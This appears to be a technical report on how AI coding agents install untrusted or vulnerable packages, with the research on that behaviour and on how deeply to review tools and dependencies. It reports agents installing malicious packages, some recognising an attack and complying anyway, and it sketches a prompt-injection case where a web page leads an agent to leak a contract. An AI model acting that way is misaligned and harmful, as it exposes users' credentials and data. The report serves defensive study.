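Agents can install untrusted code even when they follow legitimate documentation. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report on researchers who examined documentation that companies publish for AI agents. In 120 of 8,265 files, they found references to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of these and published packages that contacted the researchers' server when run. The first connection came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. Process records showed that Claude, Codex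 and another agent, Hermes, had installed packages.

This is good evidence that agents install such packages on real company machines. It doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other agents read the same files and declined to install the package. A developer who copied the command from the vendor's own page might well have installed it too.

### A check that runs before the command

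Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a fixed check of about 400 lines for Claude Code. Before the shell runs a `pip install` command, the program examines it and can block it. It applies seven rules:

- The name must not be a near miss for a popular package.
- The package must exist on PyPI.
- Its first release must be at least 30 days old.
- The command must not use a registry outside a short trusted list.
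- A requirements file must not add such a registry.
- The command must not point pip to a different configuration file.
- A pinned version must not have a known vulnerability that a later version fixes.

The check caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was tested on. It missed the package recommended in an error message, because that package exists on PyPI and breaks none of the rules. Every agent had refused to install it. The check also blocked the vulnerable versions, which every agent had installed. Combining the check with the agents' own judgment would have covered all 11 scenarios.

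False alarms seem rare. When Bagmar and Saraf tried the rules for names and sources on the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages, the check flagged five, such as `tomli`, which is one letter away from `toml`. If a project had 20 packages drawn at random from this group, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.095

That is about 10%, and the user could exempt each of these names permanently. The 0.5% figure leaves out the rule about vulnerable versions, which could raise many more alarms in old projects. It is also of little use for estimating alarms about sources, because popular packages on PyPI already come from a trusted registry. PyTorch's own index isn't on the check's trusted list, so the check would block the usual installation command for a computer with an Nvidia graphics card until the user added that index.

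Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge other limits. They had no human comparison group, so they can't say whether agents do worse than developers in a hurry. Apart from the names and vulnerable versions, each trap appeared in only one form. They tested the check on the attacks they had designed it to stop, and a new attack might get past it. The check examines only `pip install` commands, so an agent that runs `uv sync` bypasses it.

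The check's rules also miss much of the danger in legitimate packages. The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 would have passed all seven rules, because it had the right name, came from PyPI, belonged to an old package, and had no published warning at first. An npm version of the check would probably have missed the Axios attack too, because the malicious code was in a transitive dependency and this kind of check examines only packages named in the command or a requirements file.

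### When the agent picks the version

Agents also choose dependencies when they write code. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. When agents added or updated a package, 2.46% of the versions they chose had a vulnerability that was already public, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available for 87% of the vulnerable packages that agents chose.

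Agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, adding 98 overall. People introduced 659 and fixed 1,975, removing 1,316 overall. But the two groups were probably doing different work. Singla and colleagues warn that they could not match the tasks, and in their totals, human pull requests averaged almost ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two for agents. Some people may have been fixing many vulnerabilities at once in large clean-ups of old dependencies. The study is therefore stronger evidence that agents choose vulnerable versions than that they choose worse versions than people would on the same task.

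More recent models still rely on outdated knowledge. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave coding agents 60 tasks that called for a package without naming one, and repeated each task three times. Among runs where the agent declared the expected package, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39%. The rate depended heavily on the tools available. Neither model chose an outdated version on npm or PyPI, where agents mostly used commands that look up the newest release. Both chose outdated versions in all 30 runs that needed a component for GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, which has no such command.

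Sharma and colleagues then added a fixed check that blocks an outdated or nonexistent package and gives the agent the latest version number. The agent ended up with the latest release in 93% of the affected runs with Opus and 96% with DeepSeek. The researchers prefer this check to a prompt instruction, which a model can ignore.

The check still depends on the model responding sensibly. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek suspected that the check's message was an attack because the version was newer than anything in its training data. Opus did not raise this suspicion. Claude Code instructs its model to treat messages from these checks as coming from the user, while the harness that ran DeepSeek did not indicate where the message came from.

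A rule that requires the newest release also conflicts with a waiting period. If an agent had tried to pin axios 1.14.0 during the attack in March, the check would have blocked this safe version and recommended 1.14.1, the attackers' release. A safer check would recommend the newest version that has passed the waiting period, with an exception for published security fixes. Bagmar and Saraf's check avoids the conflict because it flags only versions with known vulnerabilities.

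### Scripts, binaries and deep dependencies

These experiments concern names, sources and versions. No published experiment seems to measure how often agents read install scripts, examine native binaries or look through transitive dependencies before they install a package, though a few results are closely related.

Before Opus refused the untrusted local registry in Claude Code, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked the archive, and read the file that runs on import. There it found code that searched the environment for keys and tokens. At least one model can therefore review a package carefully without being prompted. But this package came from an unusual registry and contained short, readable Python. Opus might not unpack a familiar package from PyPI, let alone dozens of its dependencies.

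Bagmar and Saraf also tested malicious code that runs at installation, using a `postinstall` script on npm and a `build.rs` program on Cargo. Sonnet and GPT-5.5 installed these packages without a warning. Opus refused only when the npm package came from a registry on the internet. In the other cases, it warned the user too late to stop the code from running. npm 12 would have blocked the `postinstall` script, but not the `build.rs` program. Since all these packages came from untrusted registries, the test can't show whether an agent would read such a script in a package from the official registry.

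An agent that notices a problem doesn't always stop. The Hacker News reports that in tests by the AI Now Institute, newer models sometimes noticed that a binary didn't match its supposed source and ran it anyway. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes three cases in which an agent recognised an attack and still complied. An experiment therefore has to record what the agent did as well as what it wrote about the package.

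Agents may also ignore evidence of a package's origin. Pipeline Mag's *AI Coding Assistants Skip the Labels Before They Install* (2026) reports an audit of 1,920 trials in which AI coding assistants looked at such evidence before installing in 0.5% of cases and never verified it. The magazine labels the article as AI-generated, so the figures should be checked against the audit itself.

npm normally works out transitive dependencies during installation, which makes them hard to check beforehand. The harness could run `npm install --package-lock-only` first, which writes the lockfile without installing the packages. A fixed check could then apply its rules for names, sources, ages and versions to every package in the lockfile, and the model could look more closely at anything unusual. Bagmar and Saraf likewise recommend that a finished version of their check examine everything the package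 manager is about to install.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would use packages that have the right name, appear to come from the official registry, and have no published vulnerability, so that an agent could detect the attack only from their contents. Researchers could put the same harmless test code, which only records that it ran, in an install script, a file that runs on import, a native binary, or a dependency three levels down. Each package would need a clean counterpart with a legitimate script or binary, so that an agent couldn't score well by refusing everything.

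Each agent would work under four conditions: no help, an instruction to inspect what it installs, a fixed check that includes a code scanner, and both the instruction and the check. A group of developers should do the same tasks to show whether agents do worse than they do. Someone who hasn't seen the check should design the attacks. The main results would be how often the test code ran, how often the agent opened the relevant file first, and how many clean packages it refused.

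Experiments need to control the harness as carefully as the model. In *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, Baltes and Treude (2026) found that 35 of 226 experiments comparing harnesses never changed the harness without changing something else, and that only 15 experiments reported the exact version of every harness. They recommend fixing the version and adding one feature at a time. Researchers could test this way whether Claude Code's pause or Copilot CLI's security instructions explain the earlier results.

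The experiment would also need more runs. If an agent catches 6 of 10 attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is 31% to 83%. If it catches 60 of 100, the interval narrows to 50% to 69%. Testing two models in each of two harnesses, with four hiding places, clean twins, four conditions and 100 runs of each combination, would take 12,800 runs, compared with the 2,070 in Bagmar and Saraf's main table.

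If unaided agents stopped nearly all the attacks in every harness and rarely refused a clean package, a fixed check would add little. If their success varied with the model and harness as much as it did for untrusted registries, users would need a check that doesn't depend on either. The fixed check could also fail, most likely on binaries and disguised code that its scanner can't analyse. Adding the model's judgement would then be worthwhile only if the two together stopped more attacks than the check alone, without refusing many more clean packages.

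## How deep a review should be

A harness can apply fixed rules to every package an agent installs, but reading code takes a person hours. Reviewers can't read everything, so they have to decide how closely to review each package. They could plausibly give every package the same review, look more closely at tools with a sensitive purpose, or look more closely at tools that can access more.

### The same review for every package

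Every package in the calendar server runs with the same access, so a package's minor role is no reason to review it less carefully. A single standard for all packages is also easy to enforce, because it doesn't require anyone to judge how dangerous a package is or let anyone avoid work by mislabelling one.

Dividing a limited review budget equally leaves very little time for each package. Suppose a team can spend 40 hours a year on the calendar server's 80 packages, which contain 240,000 lines by the earlier estimate. At 500 lines an hour, the team can read 20,000 lines, or a twelfth of each package. If an attacker hid one malicious line at random, the team would have about an 8% chance of reading it.

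A standard for every package must therefore be simple enough to automate. A harness can block install scripts, require a lockfile and a waiting period, check names and sources, and run a scanner. These measures are worth applying to every package, but the team still has to decide where to spend its 40 hours.

### What the tool is for

Setting the depth of a review by a tool's purpose is simple, because the tool's description states its purpose. A password manager gets a thorough review and a text formatter gets hardly any. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of hardware and software products, similarly grades products by their core function. Firewalls, for example, belong to a class that an outside body must assess, but products that merely contain a firewall do not. In draft guidance from March 2026, the European Commission gives the example of a router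 with a built-in firewall, which the law still treats as a router.

Suppose a developer installs a text formatter on a laptop that holds the keys to the company's production servers. The formatter runs with the developer's access, so a malicious version could read the keys and send them to an attacker. A reviewer who grades software by its purpose would approve the formatter with little scrutiny because it only adjusts spacing and line breaks.

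The npm package eslint-config-prettier contains settings that stop ESLint, a program that checks code, from contradicting the formatter Prettier. It had 30 million downloads, according to SafeDep's *eslint-config-prettier Compromised*. In July 2025, an attacker obtained a maintainer's credentials through phishing, according to Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting eslint-config-prettier package* (2025), and published malicious versions. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists four of them. Installing any of these ran a script that launched a malicious binary on Windows, though the package's purpose would have given no one a reason to look for one.

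INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-54313* (2025). This base score is the same for every installation, even though the package would do far more damage on a laptop with production keys than in an empty build container.

Lawmakers have a good reason to grade by purpose, since a manufacturer can't know what else will be on each customer's machine. The user can find that out, but purpose still helps them decide what access a tool needs. A formatter needs only the files it formats, so the user can remove its access to everything else, including the network.

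### What the tool can reach

Alternatively, the user can grade a tool by its consequence, meaning the worst that could happen if the tool were malicious, given what it can reach and whether the harm can be undone. To estimate this, the user lists the files, credentials, network addresses and other tools it can reach, and asks what an attacker could do with each. The list is an informal version of TA, Miller's loosest bound on a program's authority.

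Whether harm can be undone often matters more than how dramatic it looks. A tool that is only allowed to read customer records can do more harm than one that is allowed to delete a test database, because a company can restore the database from a backup within an hour but can't recall records that an attacker has copied.

Consequence depends on how and where a package is installed, so the same package can have different grades on different machines. If npx launches the calendar server on the laptop with production keys, the consequence includes everything those keys give access to. In the container with the proxy, the consequence is limited to the calendar and whatever the server's output can cause the agent to do. An hour of configuration can lower a tool's grade without anyone reading its code.

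The weakness of this approach is that it is harder to find out what a tool can access than what it is for. People forget which keys are on a laptop, and a token's name rarely shows everything it allows. A user who can't tell should assume the tool has the full access of the account it runs under.

### How safety engineers grade their tools

Engineers who build cars and aircraft have long had to decide how far to trust their tools. A fault in a compiler or test program can leave a dangerous error in a braking system, and engineers can't examine every tool equally closely.

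ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, rates a tool on two scales, which Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* defines. Tool impact (TI) is the possibility that a tool malfunction will introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one. Tool error detection (TD) is the confidence that other measures will prevent or catch the malfunction.

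According to Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools*, a tool gets TI1 if the engineers can argue that it can't cause or miss such an error, and TI2 otherwise. TD1 means high confidence in detection, TD2 medium, and TD3 anything less. The two ratings give a tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 or TD1 gives TCL1, which requires no further work. TI2 with TD2 gives TCL2, and TI2 with TD3 gives TCL3. At TCL2 and TCL3, the engineers must qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is trustworthy enough for the job.

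The aviation document DO-330 has five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The level depends on what the tool could do wrong and on how critical the aircraft software is, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level D, where it would be minor. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* sets out the combinations:

| Aircraft software | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and engineers skip other checks because of it | Tool could only miss an error |
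|---|---|---|---|
| Level A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Level B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Level C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Level D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A program that generates flight-control code could need TQL-1, while a program that only tests the code needs TQL-5. Rapita Systems, which sells test tools for aircraft software, gives the same levels and adds that a verification tool needs qualification only if nobody verifies its output. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215 Tool Qualification Document* says that DO-330 was also intended for other industries.

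Some ideas from both schemes apply to agents' tools. Neither scheme requires the same evidence for every tool, and itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)* stresses that the car standard does not require every tool to be qualified. Each scheme also grades a tool for a particular use, so a code generator may be TQL-1 in one aircraft system and TQL-4 in another. Both require less effort when something independent of the tool would catch its errors.

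But these schemes concern mistakes. Suppose a carmaker's engineer uses the text formatter from the earlier example. The formatter could in principle change what the code does, so it gets TI2. The compiler and the tests would almost certainly reveal such a change, which justifies TD1. The result is TCL1, so the formatter needs no qualification. That is sensible if the question is whether a faulty formatter could make the brakes fail. But the classification leaves out the production keys on the laptop, because they have nothing to do with the formatter's output.

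Detection also works differently against an attacker. A faulty tool doesn't behave better during a test, whereas malware may do so. Years of trouble-free use are good evidence that a tool has few serious faults, but weak evidence about its next release, which someone with a stolen password may publish. (Both industries have separate standards for deliberate attacks, ISO/SAE 21434 for cars and DO-326A for aircraft.)

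A reviewer could adapt the car standard by replacing tool impact with consequence and counting a safeguard only if the tool can't interfere with it. For example, a network proxy outside the container would count, but a log that the tool writes about itself would not.

### What European law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act uses core function to decide how a manufacturer must prove that a whole product is secure. For the third-party components inside the product, it uses risk. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that these components don't compromise the product's security. Recital 34 in the preamble makes the depth of this work depend on the nature of the component and its risk, and suggests one or more of four checks:

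- Does the component carry the CE marking, which shows that its manufacturer has declared it compliant?
- Does it receive regular security updates?
- Is it free of vulnerabilities listed in public databases?
- Does it pass additional security tests?

Checking for a CE marking, a history of updates and entries in a vulnerability database does little against a hijacked package. Free open-source packages normally carry no CE marking. The compromised Axios and LiteLLM packages had long histories of updates, and a database lists a malicious release only after someone has found it. In the eslint-config-prettier attack, a user reported the suspicious versions on 18 July 2025 and the vulnerability record appeared on 19 July. Only additional tests could have helped a manufacturer who installed the package before the report.

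ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes packages with bugs or no active maintainer from deliberate attacks such as account takeovers in its advice on package managers. Nesbitt (2026) approves of this distinction in *Reviewing ENISA's Package Manager Advisory*. It matters for review because a reviewer can identify an abandoned package from its update history, but not a stolen account.

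The law binds manufacturers who sell products in the EU, so someone who installs the calendar server for personal use has no such duties. A programmer who gives the server away has none either, unless they make money from it in other ways, such as by requiring users' personal data. A company that sells an agent with the server built in would have to exercise due diligence on it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the company is responsible for the security of its own product, but not for the open-source component's separate compliance.

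The legal position is less clear if the user adds the server later. The Commission's draft limits due diligence to parts of the product, which would probably exclude such a server. But manufacturers must also assess risks from outside the product and reduce them through its design. A company that sells a harness for launching strangers' MCP servers can easily foresee that one of them will be malicious, and it would struggle to defend a design that gives each server the user's full access.

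Most of these obligations apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe incident, which can include malicious code in their product. A manufacturer without lockfiles may struggle to identify within 24 hours which products contain a bad release.

The Commission's final guidance, adopted in July 2026, isn't binding. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) notes that there was not yet an official technical standard that would let manufacturers presume they complied. Manufacturers therefore still have to decide for themselves how deep a component review should go.

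### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a malicious release of a tool or one of its dependencies reaches the user in a given year. Let d be the chance that a review catches it in time, L the loss if it doesn't, and C the yearly cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, it is p × (1 − d) × L. The difference is what the review saves, so the review is worth its cost when:

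p × d × L > C

As an illustration, suppose p is 0.1%, d is 50% and a malicious calendar server would cost the company $500,000. The review is then worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $250 a year. For a tool that can deploy software to production, where the loss would be $20 million, the same review is worth $10,000 a year. If review costs $100 an hour, the company could justify spending up to two and a half hours a year on the calendar server and 100 hours on the deployment tool.

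These budgets are small compared with the cost of a full audit. Reading the calendar server's 80 packages would take 480 hours, or $48,000. If the deployment tool had a graph of the same size, reading it all would cost $9,600 a year over five years. Reading 2,000 changed lines every three months would add 16 hours a year, or $1,600, for a yearly total of $11,200, slightly more than the review is worth. Two companies that shared the work would pay $5,600 each, which is a strong argument for shared audits like those in cargo-vet.

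The least certain factor is p, the yearly chance that a particular tool delivers malware to a particular user. No public figure exists for it, and an estimate depends heavily on how the user installs the tool. In the earlier examples, an attacker had a 3.8% chance a year of taking over at least one of 39 maintainer accounts, and a project that resolves its dependencies weekly had a 1.8% chance of picking up a malicious release that stayed up for three hours. Multiplying the two gives about 0.07%, or about 0.5% for a harness that resolves its dependencies daily. If the package is so obscure that the release stays up for months, almost every active user gets it, and p is close to 3.8%. The highest estimate is more than 50 times the lowest, even though all three assume the same invented 0.1% risk per account.

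The value of a review changes in proportion:

| Chance of a malicious release per year | Value of the review if the loss is $500,000 | Value of the review if the loss is $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $25 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $250 | $10,000 |
| 1% | $2,500 | $100,000 |

It can be easier to work backwards and calculate how large p must be to justify a review. A review that costs $2,000 a year and catches half of all attacks pays for itself on the calendar server if p is above 0.8%, and on the deployment tool if p is above 0.02%. The calendar server's threshold falls within the estimated range for p, so it remains unclear whether that review is worthwhile. The deployment tool's threshold is below the whole range, so the company should review the tool unless accounts are several times safer than in the example.

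Cheaper safeguards should come first because they reduce the value of a review. A one-day waiting period would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction. If it reduced p by the same proportion, the review worth $250 would be worth only $30, and the one worth $10,000 would be worth $1,220, less than the $1,600 it costs to read the deployment tool's changes. The remaining attacks would also tend to be slow and well hidden, and reviewers catch those less often.

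Confinement reduces L instead. If the formatter runs on the laptop with production keys, L might be $20 million. In a container without keys or network access, L might be $50,000, mostly for finding and removing any damage to the source code. At a p of 0.1%, confinement saves 0.001 × $19.95 million, or nearly $20,000 a year. This is twice what a review would save, and the container may take only an afternoon to set up.

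The L in the rule should be the average loss over the attacks that might happen. Consequence describes the worst case, and many attacks would steal far less than they could. But a company that couldn't survive a $20 million loss should spend more than the average loss would justify. A company's estimate of L might also leave out losses to other people, such as customers whose records an attacker publishes.

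The Cyber Resilience Act restricts manufacturers' use of such calculations. Under the Commission's draft guidance, cost alone does not justify leaving a risk untreated if the product would then fail the Act's essential requirements. Orrick reports that the final guidance takes the same position. A manufacturer can still use these calculations to choose between two adequate safeguards, or to decide how much to do beyond the legal minimum.

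### Three tools compared

The following table is this report's own combination of the five approaches. No standard prescribes it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It is meant for a harness that already applies the automatic checks to everything.

| | Formatter, confined without secrets or network | Calendar server with its token | Deployment tool with production credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
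| Worst outcome | Plants malicious code in the files it formats | Leaks or alters appointments and misleads the agent | Replaces the software customers use, or copies their data |
| Install scripts | Block them; if the formatter needs one, choose another | Block them unless the user has read the script and approved that exact version | Block them; compile any necessary component separately |
| Native binaries | Allow them inside the sandbox | Avoid them or compile from source; otherwise compare with the publisher's own copy | Accept only binaries that someone independent has rebuilt from reviewed source |
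| Transitive dependencies | Lockfile, seven-day wait and automatic scan | The same, and read any new package | Keep them few; a person or a trusted outside auditor reads every change |
| Who approves | The fixed check in the harness | The owner of the calendar | Two people, one of them responsible for production |
| What triggers a new review | A new hook, or any request for a credential or more access | A new version of the server, or a new hook, binary, maintainer, dependency or credential | Any new version, hook, binary, maintainer or credential in the whole graph |

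The confined formatter's one remaining dangerous power is to rewrite source code that someone will later run outside the sandbox, perhaps in production. In Miller's terms, the formatter has no permission to touch the production servers but may have authority over them. Reformatting can change thousands of lines at once, and few people will read them all, but a separate program can parse each file before and after to confirm that only the layout has changed. The sandbox should also let the formatter write only to the source files it formats, not to the folders that hold hooks and editor settings.

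For the calendar server, the user reads the changes to the server itself and any package new to the dependency graph. A 25-line update takes a few minutes to read, so a year of monthly updates fits within the budget of two and a half hours. Reading 80 dependencies would exceed that budget, so the user leaves known ones to the scanner, as the table shows.

The strict rule on the deployment tool's binaries will exclude some useful software. If nobody can rebuild a tool the company needs, the company can limit the damage it could do by running it on a separate machine with a short-lived credential for one service. A developer who works alone can't get a second approval, but they could keep production credentials off their laptop and let a hosted build service deploy the software after they approve each release.

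In this scheme, the agent does not approve anything, because an attacker may have written the text it reads. But it can do much of the preparation, such as listing the changes, explaining an unfamiliar function and suggesting what to read first.

### When to review again

An approval applies to a particular version with particular access. npm can show some of the warning signs in a new version without installing it:

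```
npm view tidy-calendar-mcp@1.4.3 scripts dependencies maintainers
npm diff --diff=tidy-calendar-mcp@1.4.2 \
         --diff=tidy-calendar-mcp@1.4.3 --diff-name-only
```

The first command lists the package's declared scripts, its direct dependencies and the accounts that can publish it. The second lists the files that differ between the two versions. For the malicious version 10.1.7 of eslint-config-prettier, a comparison would have shown a new install script, `install.js`, and a new binary, `node-gyp.dll`, whose name imitates that of the build program node-gyp. A package of settings needs neither file, so a reviewer could have stopped there without analysing the binary.

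The Axios attack would have triggered a new review because it added a dependency with an install script, and the MemOS plugin attack because it added a binary. But the AsyncAPI and dforge-mcp attackers changed only ordinary code, so a user who reviewed again only after a new hook, binary or maintainer would have missed both. The company therefore has to review every new version of a tool that has production credentials. It can limit the work by updating every three months, except for security fixes.

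A new maintainer is weak evidence of an attack by itself. Projects often change hands, and in most account takeovers the list of maintainers stays the same. The xz attacker, who joined the project openly, spent years making useful contributions. A sensible response is to read the next few releases more closely without blocking them.

European law requires a manufacturer to reassess a product, or have it reassessed, after a "substantial modification". A software update counts if it changes the product's intended purpose in a way the manufacturer hadn't foreseen, or if it increases the risk. Security fixes and small visual changes usually don't count. This rule works for honest manufacturers because they know what they have changed, but a user can't rely on the author's description of a release, since an attacker will present a malicious one as a minor fix.

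### If attackers target the lightly reviewed tools

Critics of graded review systems point out that attackers can study the grades too. If everyone examines deployment tools and ignores formatters, attackers will target formatters. The eslint-config-prettier attack shows they are willing to use such packages.

This is a strong objection to grading by purpose, because a package's purpose stays the same wherever it runs. Grading by reach puts an unconfined formatter on the laptop with production keys in the same group as the deployment tool. Spending 100 hours a year reading a formatter's code would be absurd, so the user has a good reason to confine it instead.

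Attackers might still prefer confined tools because nobody reads their code. Suppose this made a malicious release ten times as likely, raising p from 0.1% to 1%. With a loss of $50,000, a review that caught half the attacks would be worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $50,000 = $250 a year, which still pays for only a few hours. This conclusion holds only while the confinement works. If planted code in a formatted file could reach production unnoticed, the loss would be $20 million again, so comparing files before and after formatting is as important as the container.

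### Tools that are harmless only apart

A user may grade each tool correctly and still misjudge the agent that runs them all. Suppose one tool can read a folder of contracts but has no network access, and another can fetch web pages but can't read files. Each could do only modest harm by itself. But if a web page contains an instruction to read a contract and include its text in the next web address the agent fetches, and the model obeys, the two tools together can leak the contract.

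The calendar server can act through the deployment tool, just as it could send mail in the earlier example. If the agent can deploy without approval, the calendar server could harm production, no matter how well its container is built.

Checking tools in pairs soon becomes impractical, since ten tools form 45 pairs, and it misses some attacks that need three tools. It is simpler to treat everything the agent can reach as one set and rate each tool by the harm the whole set could do, unless something outside the model keeps the tools apart. For most people's agents, this would put nearly every tool in the top group.

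The user can avoid that by dividing the work between agents. One agent could handle mail and appointments, and another, with no access to either, could deploy software. This is less convenient than using a single agent, and it fails if the agents exchange messages freely. A user who wants a single agent can instead require a person's approval for the few irreversible actions, such as deploying to production or sending files to a new address. These approval requests have to be rare, or the user will stop reading them.

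### Access that grows after approval

Tools tend to gain access over time. A calendar server might start with permission to read appointments, then get permission to create them, and later receive a broader token because the old one caused an error. Each change is small and has a good reason, so nobody thinks to repeat the review. After a year, a tool that passed a light review may hold permissions that would have required a strict one.

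The user can guard against this by recording the access together with the approval. For the calendar server, such a record might look like this (the format is invented):

```
tool:      tidy-calendar-mcp 1.4.2
secrets:   CALENDAR_TOKEN (read and create appointments)
network:   api.calendar.example
files:     /home/ana/mcp/calendar-data
approved:  Ana, 5 October 2026
expires:   5 April 2027
```

Before each launch, the harness could compare the record with the actual configuration and refuse to start the server if the configuration includes a folder, address or secret that is not in the record. The agent must not be able to edit the record, or it could approve its own changes. Reviewers should also recheck the existing tools whenever the agent is given a new one, because the existing tools may now be able to act through it.

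A local record doesn't show changes made on the remote service. If an administrator gives Ana's account access to the directors' calendars, the token in the configuration stays the same, but the server can now read the directors' appointments. Ana has to check with the calendar service what the token allows by the expiry date, and she should do so sooner if her job or her account's permissions change.
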